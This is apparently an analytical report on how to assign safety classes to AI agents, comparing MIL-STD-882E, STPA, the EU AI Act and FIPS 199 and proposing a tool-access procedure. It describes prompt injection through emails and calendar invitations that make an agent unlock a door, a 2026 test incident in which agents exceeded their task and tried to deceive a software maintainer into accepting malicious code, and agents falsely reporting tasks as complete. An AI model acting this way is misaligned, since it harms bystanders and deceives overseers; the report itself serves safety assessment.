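MIL-STD-882E dates from 2012, and the Pentagon first changed it in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. Two Pentagon officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), reported in a presentation titled *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard but had not yet decided whether to revise or replace it. In May 2026, the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement for one of its test centres. The supplement still uses 882E, with an adapted version of the software table.

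### These methods start from a list of functions

To classify a system by the consequences of its failure, engineers need to find out what could go wrong, and the usual methods start from what the system is meant to do.

One of these methods is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). Analysts list the system's functions and combine each one with guidewords such as "loss of function", "more than intended" and "incorrect direction". For example, one function of the lane-keeping system is to calculate the steering needed to bring the car back to its path. When analysts combine this function with "incorrect direction", the malfunction is steering the wrong way, and the hazard is that the car leaves its lane. NHTSA's analysts listed 24 functions and applied seven guidewords to each. They found 153 possible malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard.

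Failure modes and effects analysis can begin in the same way, as the version NHTSA used did. MIL-STD-882E assigns control categories to particular software functions, and IEC 61508 applies only if the system has a safety function. All three standards therefore depend partly on function, even though they classify by consequence. If a maker leaves a function off the list, the analysts may never examine its hazards.

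A general-purpose agent has no such list of functions. "Help with everyday tasks" is too vague to combine with a guideword, and the specific functions appear only when a user types a request. McDermid and colleagues explain that engineers can say what a conventional system is deviating from because its scope is narrow. For AI, they suggest that analysts could start from general ways it goes wrong, such as meeting conditions unlike its training data, and work out what each would mean in a particular application. They call this idea speculative.

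### Starting from losses: STPA

The main alternative is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. It starts from the losses people want to avoid and treats safety as a problem of control. A system becomes hazardous when a controller, which can be software or a person, gives an unsafe command or fails to give a necessary one.

The oven in Case A can show how the method works:

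1. **Define the losses.** Someone is burned or killed in a house fire.
2. **Identify the hazards.** The oven is on and nobody is at home.
3. **Draw the control structure.** The user instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the oven, and the oven reports its state. The user can also turn the oven on and off by hand.
4. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The agent turns the oven on when the house is empty, or it does not turn the oven off when the last person leaves. It might also turn the oven off too late.
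5. **Look for causes.** The agent may have an outdated calendar, confuse two users or obey an instruction hidden in an email.

Each unsafe action leads to a constraint, such as a rule that the oven must not start unless someone at home has confirmed it. The analysts don't need to know whether the agent was trying to cook dinner or answer an email when it sent the command.

In the lane-keeping study, NHTSA used both HAZOP and STPA. The STPA analysts started from a single loss, a vehicle crash, and found 48 unsafe control actions, 21 of them by the driver. In one example, every part works as designed, but the system switches itself off because the driver is not paying attention, which leaves nobody steering. The two methods produced almost the same hazards. Analysts found five with HAZOP and six with STPA, and decided that the sixth was part of another. The study therefore does not show that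 STPA finds more hazards in a product with a well-defined job. STPA is more useful for agents mainly because analysts can start without a list of functions.

STPA still requires a list of the commands that the agent can give, which means an inventory of its tools. This is easy for an oven with an on switch, an off switch and a temperature setting, but much harder for a web browser, which is one tool that can give access to thousands of services. STPA also does not produce a safety class. NHTSA's analysts used it to find the hazards and then rated them on the scales in ISO 26262.

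### STPA for language-model agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in an agent's workflow and derive safety requirements from them. The requirements are then turned into formal rules about where data may go and in what order the agent may use its tools. Software can enforce these rules regardless of the model's output. In Case A, such a rule might forbid the agent from unlocking the door during any task in which it has read an email from a stranger. Doshi and colleagues also want agents to rely less on asking users for confirmation.

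They focus on business software, and their examples of harm are leaked data and overwritten records. The method should extend to physical harm, since STPA came from engineering. But rules about data and the order of tool use would not be enough, because the agent's software may have no record of whether someone is standing near a machine or whether a house is empty.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. The controllers in the study include the language model, a layer that validates its output, a voting system and an on-call engineer. The analysis produced 21 principles for the tool's output and 8 for the system around it, each linked to the point in the code that enforces it. This is good evidence that STPA can be applied to systems that contain a language model. But the tool has one job, which its developers chose, so the study does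 not address the hardest problem with general-purpose agents, which is that their developers do not fix their jobs in advance.

Bellay and colleagues argue for the approach behind STPA but do not carry out an analysis. They compare agents with human workers. Safety engineers accept that people will make mistakes, so they design the surrounding system to prevent or limit the damage. Bellay and colleagues recommend doing the same for agents, for example by restricting an agent's commands to a narrow language that other software can check. In one of their examples, a tool labeled "deliver pizza" actually fires a cannon. A well-behaved model could cause a disaster with this tool, and testing the model alone would not reveal the danger.

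### Would every agent be in the top class?

If assessors classify agents by the worst thing they could do, nearly all agents might be in the top class. An agent with a web browser can reach almost anything that has a login page, including door locks and industrial controls. Someone could die, so the severity is catastrophic, and the agent acts alone, so it is in control category 1. An assistant that its owner uses only for shopping lists would then have the same index as missile guidance software.

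This would be expensive and would make the class less useful, because a regulator could not use it to decide which products to inspect first. Companies would have a strong incentive to treat the paperwork as a formality, especially under a standard like MIL-STD-882E, which allows a manager to ask for a high risk to be accepted instead of doing the work.

The usual reply is that a class applies to a deployment, not to a model, and the standards support this. The Department of Defense defines a control category by the software's role "in context with its system behavior", which is why the same model had an index of 3 and then 1 in Case C. NHTSA notes that the same unwanted swerve can have a lower class when a brake fault causes it than when a steering fault does, because a driver whose brakes have failed can still steer. McDermid and colleagues give a similar example of a robot placed first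 in a care home and then in a factory. On this view, the shopping-list assistant is in a low class as long as its permissions keep it away from anything dangerous.

This is a good answer for a chemical plant, where engineers control the permissions and can record them, but it is less convincing for a home. The class is valid only while the deployment stays the same, and the Department of Defense requires its program offices to keep checking for changes to a system's interfaces, users and software after it enters service. A household has no such office, and an owner who connects a new device cannot see enough of the agent's design to reclassify it.

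Classifying each deployment separately can also hide a risk they share. If a million homes use the same model, one bad update could turn on thousands of ovens on the same night. McDermid and colleagues call this a common mode failure, in which systems fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they share a software design. MIL-STD-882E partly accounts for large numbers in its probability scale, where a "remote" accident is unlikely for a single item but can reasonably be expected somewhere in a fleet, but its software table has no equivalent. An assessor could correctly give each home a modest class and still miss the danger from the update, so someone would also have to assess the shared model.

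## The European test that joins function and consequence

For AI in regulated products such as lifts and gas appliances, the EU's AI Act can class a system as a "safety component" because of either what it is for or what its failure could do. The component is high-risk only if it belongs to a product that is covered by one of the EU's listed safety laws and needs an outside assessment. The product requirement matters a lot for general-purpose agents, because an agent can control a dangerous appliance without legally being part of it.

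### Two ways to be a safety component

Under Article 3(14), part of a product or AI system is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure or malfunction "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Some product laws define safety components differently, but the European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that only the Article 3(14) definition applies here.

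The function limb covers systems whose providers intend them to prevent or reduce risks. The Commission's examples include a camera system that stops a robot when someone enters its cell and an AI system on a train that monitors speed limits to prevent collisions. Supervising another safety system also counts as a safety function. If a provider sells an agent to check that a gas alarm is working, the agent has a safety function even though only the alarm detects gas.

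Under the European test, failure includes wrong or late outputs, loss of service, and performance that drifts over time. The cause can lie outside the product, such as input in a format the developers did not foresee. By the same reasoning, an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in an email has probably malfunctioned, although a provider might argue that an attack is different from a failure. The failure must create a danger that is more than theoretical, for example when the AI puts a product into an unsafe state or blocks a protective response. Inconvenience and purely financial losses do not count.

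The Commission summarises the function limb as based on intent and the failure limb as based on consequences and risk. Providers have more control over the function limb because they write the documents and advertising that count as evidence. The main evidence for the failure limb is the system's architecture and an analysis of how it can fail. Providers can still influence the result by changing the design, for example by adding a mechanical limit so that a fault in the AI no longer endangers anyone.

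### The Commission's examples

The draft guidelines include these six systems:

| AI system | Stated purpose | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Energy efficiency | Carbon monoxide, fire or explosion | Yes, if the appliance's design allows this result |
| Heating scheduler | Saving energy by learning household habits | Discomfort or a higher bill | No |
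| Smart thermostat | Comfort and energy efficiency | Usually discomfort or a higher bill | Usually not |
| Lift door controller | Efficient operation | Injury to a passenger | It can be |
| Crop sprayer | Efficient use of chemicals | Harm to people nearby | It can be |
| Music recommender in a toy | Recommending music | No danger | No |

As described, none of these systems has a safety function, so their results differ only because of the part of the test that concerns failure. The music recommender is harmless partly because it can only choose music. If the toy's maker replaced the recommender with an agent that also controlled the toy's motors, someone would have to analyse how the new system could fail.

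The thermostat is the hardest to classify. The Commission would treat it as a safety component if its maker also intended it to prevent a danger, or if its failure could cause more than discomfort. In a footnote, the Commission adds that the classification of thermostats, door locks and child locks can depend on the product's design and the reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, especially for children or vulnerable people. For example, a cold night that most adults would find merely unpleasant can be dangerous for a frail person who lives alone. Foreseeable conditions therefore affect classification here, whereas under Article 6(2) only the intended purpose counts.

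The Commission lists irrigation optimisation as an AI function that endangers nobody, but notes that such a system may still be a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property in a particular product.

### What the July amendment changed

The EU amended these rules in July 2026. The European Parliament had approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

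In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council say the old definition of a safety component was too unclear for providers to apply and could put systems in the high-risk class without enough justification. They wanted the term to include only AI that could harm people or property. The recital then explains what a safety function is, in almost the same words as the Commission's draft. It introduces this explanation with "First", but makes no second point and does not explain the part of the definition about failure.

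The amendment wrote the meaning of a safety function into Article 3(14) and added three paragraphs to Article 6:

- **Article 6(1a)** excludes AI systems whose only uses are things like convenience, automation, quality control, helping users or improving performance, as long as those uses have nothing to do with safety.
- **Article 6(1b)** makes an AI system a safety component despite that exclusion if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
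- **Article 6(1c)** concerns products that need an outside assessment only because of other risks, such as radio interference. These products do not meet the assessment condition for the high-risk class.

Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) together change less than the exclusion alone suggests. The combustion optimiser seems to be excluded because it improves performance, but Article 6(1b) brings it back in if its failure could cause an explosion. The heating scheduler remains excluded. The Commission's draft reached the same results under the old wording. A provider cannot rely on a convenience purpose until it has checked what harm a failure could cause, so the consequence test takes priority over the function test.

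The exclusion depends on what a system is "solely used" for, which the maker of a general-purpose agent may not know. Article 6(1b) also applies when a failure "would" endanger health and safety, while the Commission's draft uses "could" for the failure limb. The difference could matter for agents because most of their mistakes are harmless. A provider might argue that an agent's failure would not normally endanger anyone, and an assessor could reply that one realistic dangerous failure is enough. The assessor's argument seems stronger, because even a faulty gas optimiser would often just waste fuel.

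### The product and the outside assessment

Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it meets two conditions, according to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*. The system must be intended for use as a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. A safety component is therefore not high-risk under Article 6(1) if its product doesn't need that assessment.

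Annex I lists laws rather than individual products. The laws cover household products such as toys and gas appliances, as well as lifts, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other products. The Act does not extend these laws to new products, so a dangerous AI system can fall outside Article 6(1) if no listed law covers the equipment it controls.

An AI system is a product in its own right if its provider sells it independently, it has its own intended purpose, and a listed law regulates it directly. Some software meets these conditions under the machinery law. A general-purpose agent usually would not, because no listed law regulates help with everyday tasks.

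The assessment condition depends on existing procedures in product law. The EU has eight main procedures, called modules A to H. Under module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. The other modules generally involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has approved to carry out assessments. Gas appliances meet this condition because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/426* (2016) provides for a notified body to examine an appliance's technical design and certify that it meets the requirements.

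Some laws, including the one on toys, allow a manufacturer to use module A only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission's draft treats products under these laws as meeting the assessment condition even if the manufacturer chooses module A, so the choice of procedure does not affect the AI system's class.

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer may choose to assess its own product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or similar specifications from the Commission, for all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Most of those standards were still under development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. Under the same article, manufacturers don't have to choose an outside assessment just because a product contains high-risk AI. It is unclear how these provisions would work together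 if the remaining standards were still missing in 2028.

Article 6(1c) mainly affects connected devices. According to the draft guidelines, manufacturers can assess the safety of radio equipment themselves, without following harmonised standards. Some radio equipment may still need an outside assessment of its use of the radio spectrum, but under Article 6(1c) that assessment does not count towards high-risk classification. A smart thermostat regulated only as radio equipment therefore seems to fall outside the high-risk class, even if its failure could injure someone.

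Notified bodies may still have to assess agents in other products. The amendment added a list of AI technologies that these bodies must use to describe what they are qualified to assess. One entry covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI".

### Is a cloud agent a component of a boiler?

Suppose the home assistant in Case A runs on its maker's servers, and a family links it to the online account for their gas boiler. The agent sends a target temperature to the boiler maker's interface, which passes it to the controller in the boiler. The gas law covers the boiler, and a notified body has examined its design. The agent could be high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a component of the boiler.

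An agent does not have to be inside the product to be high-risk. Article 6(1) applies even if a company sells the AI system separately, and the Commission's draft says that a remote service can qualify if it meets all the conditions.

But under the draft, a safety component must also be, or be intended to be, part of a regulated product. The gas law similarly covers "fittings", which are safety, controlling or regulating devices designed to be fitted into an appliance, according to EUR-Lex's *Appliances burning gaseous fuels*. An agent that sets the temperature controls the boiler in the everyday sense, but nobody designed it to be fitted into one. The gas law does not determine what "component" means in the AI Act, but it makes it harder to argue that any software able to send a command is part of the boiler. The notified body may also have examined the boiler years before the agent existed.

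The family's agent is therefore probably not a component. Its role is closer to that of a person turning the temperature dial. If the boiler's maker instead supplied the agent as a remote service that adjusted combustion, the service would be part of the product and the Commission's gas example would apply. The case would be harder if the maker recommended another company's agent in its instructions, especially if the boiler did not work properly without it.

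The law firm Arthur Cox reads the draft guidelines as extending one of their principles to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. That extension would not help much here, because setting a room temperature is not a high-risk purpose.

Even if the agent were a component, its failure would have to endanger people or property. The European Union's gas law requires manufacturers to design appliances that stay safe when a controlling device fails. The European Commission's guidance on that law requires manufacturers to document a risk analysis and lists explosion and fire among the relevant risks. A boiler that complies should therefore not cause an explosion or fire, whatever temperature the agent requests.

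The agent can still leave a frail person without heating in winter. The boiler's controller cannot prevent this because it cannot tell a mistaken command to switch off from a deliberate one. The notified body would probably miss this risk when examining the boiler, because the risk comes from the agent's access to the boiler. The AI Act would not require anyone else to assess the risk unless the agent were high-risk for another reason.

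### "Intended to be used"

The failure limb applies whatever the provider intended, but Article 6(1) also requires that a system "is intended to be used as a safety component". This wording is the same in the European Commission's *Article 6*, which has the text from before the amendment, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, which has the amended text.

On a narrow reading, the provider must intend the system to protect people. A lift maker that uses AI to operate the doors efficiently has no such intention, so the system would not be high-risk even if the doors could crush someone's hand. But this reading would leave the part of the test about failure with almost no effect on classification, and would make it hard to explain why the legislature added Article 6(1b).

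On a broader reading, the provider only has to intend the system to do a particular job in the product. Article 3(14) then determines whether that job makes the system a safety component. The lift maker intends the AI to move the doors, and a failure in that job could injure someone, so the system can be high-risk. This reading is probably the better one because it fits the Commission's examples and gives Article 6(1b) a purpose.

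Even on the broader reading, the provider must intend the system to have a role in that product. A lift maker intends its door controller to be in the lift, but the maker of a general-purpose agent may never have thought about boilers. For many agents, the assessment would end before anyone considered what a failure could do.

Advertising could change this result. The European Commission applies its draft general principles to regulated products as well as to the listed uses, and paragraph 12 of those principles covers systems with a very broad stated purpose. If a company advertises an agent as able to run every device in the home, a regulator could argue that its intended purpose includes controlling boilers. The regulator would still have to show that the agent is a component.

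### Damage to property

Article 3(14) covers danger to people or property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". The difference matters for systems that could cause expensive damage without endangering anyone.

Suppose a boiler maker sells its own AI heating scheduler with the boiler. During a freeze, the scheduler turns off the heating in an empty holiday home, and the pipes burst and flood the building. The failure endangered property, so the scheduler seems to meet the definition in Article 3(14). But its purpose is convenience, which Article 6(1a) excludes, and Article 6(1b) brings back only systems that endanger health and safety. Read literally, these paragraphs mean the scheduler is not a safety component.

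A regulator could answer that Article 6(1a) does not exclude the scheduler, because that provision covers only "non-safety related aspects" of convenience. If preventing damage to property is part of safety, heating that stops pipes from freezing is related to safety. Recital 7 supports this argument because it repeatedly refers to the health and safety of "persons or property". The legislature also kept the reference to property when it amended the definition in Article 3(14).

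The omission may be a drafting mistake. The European Parliament's summary has the same inconsistency, since it refers to the safety of people or property in one sentence and only to health or safety risks in the next. Fires and explosions usually threaten people too, so the wording is more likely to matter for floods, frost damage and ruined crops.

### The separate route for machinery

The July amendment moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Article 6(1) still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to that AI. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law. In recital 42, the Parliament and Council explain that applying both laws together could cause overlaps and that they wanted simpler rules for machinery.

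The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until AI standards specifically for machinery exist, manufacturers can use the standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an explanatory page on the amendment, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That is true of the requirements that the Commission must copy. Article 25, which determines who takes on a provider's duties when a system's purpose changes, is not among them, and it no longer applies directly to AI covered by the machinery law. If a factory's owner gave an agent a new role in controlling a machine, responsibility for the change would therefore depend on the machinery law.

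The camera system that stops a robot would probably follow this route, and the crop sprayer might too. The Commission's draft guidelines do not yet reflect the change.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislature postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new machinery requirements must also apply by 2 August 2028.

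Before then, the Commission must publish guidelines, due by 1 August 2027, on how manufacturers can combine the AI Act with other product laws. By 2 August 2027, it must also adopt legislation specifying where some of the AI Act's requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent protection.

The amendment also clarified that the exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole type and model if the provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the rules start (recital 39). A company could begin selling a gas boiler with an AI combustion optimiser in July 2028 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, as long as it did not significantly change the AI system's design.

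## From tool access to worst consequence

The European test can miss a dangerous agent that is not part of a regulated product. An assessor can avoid this by starting from the agent's tool access, since a general-purpose agent has a list of tools even though it has no list of functions.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) start from a similar place in their legal analysis, *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They conclude that a provider's basic task is to list everything the agent can do to the outside world, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They use this inventory to work out which EU laws apply. It can also help an assessor assign a safety class if they add how bad each outcome could be.

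### The procedure

1. **List the tools, accounts and devices.** Include anything the agent can reach through another service. One link to a smart-home hub may give access to every device in the house.
2. **Separate reading from acting.** For each entry, record whether the agent can only read it or can also change something. If it reads text, record who can write that text.
3. **List the reachable actions.** Include sequences that use more than one tool.
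4. **Grade the worst credible harm from each.** This depends on the setting, such as who lives in the house or what the plant produces.
5. **Take the highest grade.** This is the agent's class in that setting.

Step 2 depends on permissions that software enforces, not on instructions to the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model told "do not delete files" may still delete them, for instance after a prompt injection. Their example is an email-summarising agent, which only needs to read the inbox. If its connection to the mail service also allows sending and deleting, the assessor has to list both as reachable actions, even if the agent's instructions forbid them.

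Some tools that look read-only can also send information out. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain private details that the agent has just read.

The word "credible" in step 4 keeps the assessor from listing every imaginable disaster. One workable test is whether the assessor can describe a chain of events from the action to the injury in which each event has happened before or could easily happen in that setting. The procedure grades severity rather than risk because it leaves out the probability that the agent will fail. That probability is omitted mainly because a failure rate for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next version.

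### The high-water mark in FIPS 199

Taking the highest grade is an established practice in computer security. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, applies it to most US federal computer systems. Officials consider three ways in which security can fail. Someone might see information they should not (a loss of confidentiality), someone might change or destroy it (integrity), or people might be unable to use it when they need it (availability). They grade the potential impact of each:

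- **Low** means a limited effect, such as minor harm to individuals.
- **Moderate** means a serious effect, which can include significant harm to individuals but not death or life-threatening injury.
- **High** means a severe or catastrophic effect, which can include death or life-threatening injury.

Most systems hold several types of information. For each of the three objectives, the system gets the highest grade of any type it holds, which NIST calls the "high water mark":

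impact(system, objective) = max over information types *i* of impact(*i*, objective)

One of the agency's examples is a control system at a power plant that supplies a large military installation. The system holds live sensor data and routine administrative records. Corrupted or missing sensor data would have a high impact, while the administrative records are rated low on every objective. The whole system is therefore rated high for integrity and availability, regardless of how much of its data is routine.

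The rule for agents has the same form, but the maximum is over sequences of actions:

class(*T*, *E*) = max over sequences *s* in *R*(*T*) of harm(*s*, *E*)

Here *T* is the agent's tools and permissions, *R*(*T*) is the set of all action sequences they allow, and *E* is the setting. The term harm(*s*, *E*) is the grade of the worst credible harm from sequence *s* in that setting.

The change from information to actions matters because of an assumption in a footnote to FIPS 199. NIST acknowledges that running programs also need protection and could be categorised too, but to keep the method simple, it assumes that the grades for the information already cover the worst case, so officials can leave the programs out. This assumption is reasonable for a records database but much less so for an agent. An inbox full of dinner invitations holds low-impact information, but an agent that reads it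 may also be able to open a door. An official could still get the right result by treating commands to the lock as a type of information with a high integrity grade, but would first have to realise that a message from a stranger can produce such a command.

A single maximum also loses detail. FIPS 200, a companion standard, reduces the three grades to the highest one, called the high-water mark. The committee that sets security rules for US national security systems did not adopt this approach (CNSS, 2014). An agent's assessor can keep some of the detail by recording which sequence produced the highest grade and which others came close, so that the owner knows which permission to remove.

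### Case A, one tool at a time and then together

Suppose the home assistant in Case A works for a healthy couple with two children in a town with cold winters. Their calendar contains no medical entries. The illustrative grades below use NIST's three levels and count only injury and physical damage, not harm to privacy.

| Tool access | Worst credible harm with this tool alone | Grade |
|---|---|---|
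| Email, read only | The family misses a message | Low |
| Calendar, read and change | The family misses an appointment | Low |
| Front-door lock | A passing thief finds the door unlocked | Moderate |
| Heating | Pipes burst during a freeze | Moderate |
| Oven | Something left in the oven starts a fatal fire | High |

The assistant's class is high because of the oven. If the family disconnects the oven, the highest grade in the table falls to moderate, and an assessor who relied only on that grade would lower the class.

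An assistant with access to both the calendar and the lock is more dangerous than one with access to only one of them. Anyone who knows the family's email address can send an invitation, and its text appears in the calendar, where the assistant reads it when someone asks about the day's plans. If the text contains an instruction and the assistant obeys it, the door may open at a time the sender chose, while the sender is outside and someone is asleep upstairs. The worst credible harm is now a violent attack, so the class remains high. Researchers have already used calendar invitations to make a commercial assistant operate devices in a home.

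In general, adding a tool never removes a sequence that was already possible, so the class of the whole agent is at least as high as the highest class of any single tool:

class(*T*, *E*) ≥ max over tools *t* in *T* of class({*t*}, *E*)

The two sides are equal only if no combination of tools can cause a worse consequence than its tools can cause separately, so the assessor has to check the combinations. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Task labels, like grades for single tools, can miss the risks of combinations. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) places scheduling in the second-lowest of four risk tiers, which suits an agent with access only to a calendar but not one that can also operate a lock.

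A shortcut is to look for dangerous combinations of roles. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three properties that together let an attacker steal data from an agent. Meta published a broader version in October 2025, and Spain's data protection authority adopted it as the "rule of 2" in February 2026. As Nannini and colleagues describe the authority's version, an agent should not do all three of these things without human oversight:

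- process untrusted input
- access sensitive data
- take autonomous action that affects individuals

Case A has all three properties, since invitations are untrusted, the calendar shows when the house is empty, and the lock affects whoever is inside. But the rule permits any two, and an attack through the lock needs only the untrusted invitation and control of the lock, because an intruder, unlike a data thief, doesn't need access to private data. To assess the risk of physical harm, an assessor should therefore look closely at any agent that reads strangers' text and can also act on something dangerous.

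### Which failures to assume

Step 4 requires the assessor to assume that the agent will fail in particular ways. Five kinds of failure cover most cases:

| Failure | Example in Case A |
|---|---|
| Wrong action | The agent sets the oven to 250°C instead of 150°C |
| Missing action | It does not turn the heating back on before a freeze |
| Late action | It locks the door an hour after the family has left |
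| Unrequested action | It sees "dinner with guests" in the calendar and turns on the oven |
| Action caused by prompt injection | It unlocks the door because an invitation told it to |

The first four resemble the unsafe control actions that engineers look for in STPA. *AgentDoG* (2026), a paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory about software that monitors agents, has a longer list that includes choosing the right tool with the wrong settings, acting without confirmation, and omitting or reordering steps in a procedure. It has no separate entry for late actions, perhaps because timing matters less in office software than in controlling an oven.

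The laboratory also classifies the source of a risk separately from the agent's behaviour and the resulting harm. Prompt injection is a source and unlocking the door is a behaviour, so the last row of the table overlaps with the others. It still deserves its own row because an attacker can choose both the action and the moment, whereas a random mistake would probably unlock the door when nobody is outside.

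Assessors have good reason to assume that prompt injection is possible. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. That model is now several generations old, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents. A flaw that researchers reported in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant for office work, is more persuasive. It allowed a specially written email to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that the flaw has since been patched.

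One failure can also cause another. In Case A, the agent might enter a holiday in the wrong week and then turn off the heating while the family is at home.

The assessor should not assume that the agent will report its own failures. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported a task as complete when the system's state showed otherwise. If the assistant wrongly reports that the door is locked, the family has little reason to check.

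### Browsers, shells and screen control

The procedure works best when each tool allows only a few actions, such as locking or unlocking a door. Three common tools have no such limit. A browser can open any website, and a shell, which runs typed commands, can run programs the agent has just written. Screen control lets the agent see the display and use the pointer and keyboard, so it can do almost anything the user can do on that computer.

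Any of them can undo a decision made elsewhere in the inventory. Suppose the family refuses to link the assistant to the door lock but lets it use a browser that has saved the password for the lock maker's website. The assistant could then open the door through the website, even without a lock tool.

Nannini and colleagues report that the draft European standard on AI cybersecurity identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They also describe how Shapira and colleagues attacked working agents that had a shell, email and a lasting memory. The agents ran destructive commands, obeyed people who were not their owners, and in some cases allowed a partial takeover of the system.

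An assessor can make the list more manageable by recording destinations instead of actions. For a browser, these are the sites where it is logged in and the devices it can reach on the home network. The list is still incomplete, because the agent may be able to open new accounts. If nobody can complete it, the cautious choice is to put the agent in the top class until something outside the model limits its reach, such as a filter that permits only ten websites. That filter would make the agent less useful to some customers, who buy it because it can use the whole web.

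### An agent that went beyond its task

An incident in July 2026 is evidence against one possible defence of function-based classification, that an agent will do only what its task requires, whatever else it could do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge. *Incident Report*, which UK AISI published that August, describes 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations outside the test.

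Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute counted, and an OpenAI model took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

The institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools for the challenge, but the same connection let them reach people. An assessor who looked only at the task would have listed actions on a simulated network and missed those that the agents' access allowed on the rest of the internet.

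UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) examines why the model behaved this way. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. These problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

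The incident doesn't show how often a home assistant would misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, but the institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards in those runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its scope. However, UK AISI found that agents sometimes went beyond it even when they had the instructions they needed. The maximum rule requires only that the harmful actions were within reach, so it doesn't need a failure rate. The incident shows that an agent may take such actions without being asked.

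### When to classify again

At least five kinds of change can make a class out of date:

| Change | Example | Effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The family links the lock to an assistant that had only a calendar | Adds sequences, including some that use the older tools |
| Wider permission | The plant's owner in Case C lets the agent change set points | Turns reading into acting |
| New source of text | The family lets the assistant read messages from the public | Gives strangers a way to influence existing tools |
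| New users or setting | A frail grandparent moves in | Makes the same action more harmful |
| Model update | The provider replaces the model with a more capable one | May let the agent find sequences that the old one could not |

The last row needs explaining because the formula contains tools and a setting but no model. Assessors would not need to repeat their work after an update if they had listed every sequence that the permissions allow, but in practice they leave out sequences that seem too difficult for the agent. UK AISI made a judgment of this kind when it gave earlier models open internet access. It considered the risk acceptable at the time and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

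Nobody is well placed to notice all five changes. The provider can see a new tool or permission in its own software, but only the family knows that a grandparent has moved in. The maker of the lock might add a function through an update that neither the provider nor the family reads about. A new tool that cannot change anything, send information out or bring in text from strangers will rarely raise the class, so the provider's software could approve it automatically without a full analysis.

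Memory makes the analysis harder because a sequence can extend over several days. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that an agent may save harmful content from one session and later treat it as legitimate knowledge. This could defeat a rule against unlocking the door during any task in which the agent has read a stranger's email. The agent could save an instruction from such an email on Monday and follow it on Thursday, unlocking the door during a task that involves no email. The assessor therefore has to list memory as a tool that can carry strangers' text.

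### Substantial modification and drift

The AI Act has its own trigger for a new assessment, called a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after a system goes on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

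This trigger can miss the changes in the table. If a provider's documents already cover door locks and the provider has assessed the risk, linking a lock is a planned change, not a substantial modification, even though it may raise the class of that household's agent from low to high. An agent that is not high-risk usually has no initial conformity assessment to compare the change against. The home assistant could therefore gain a lock, an oven and a browser without a substantial modification under the Act.

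The European Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, has a test that is closer to the maximum rule. According to Nannini and colleagues, a software change makes something a new product if three conditions are met:

- It alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
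- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

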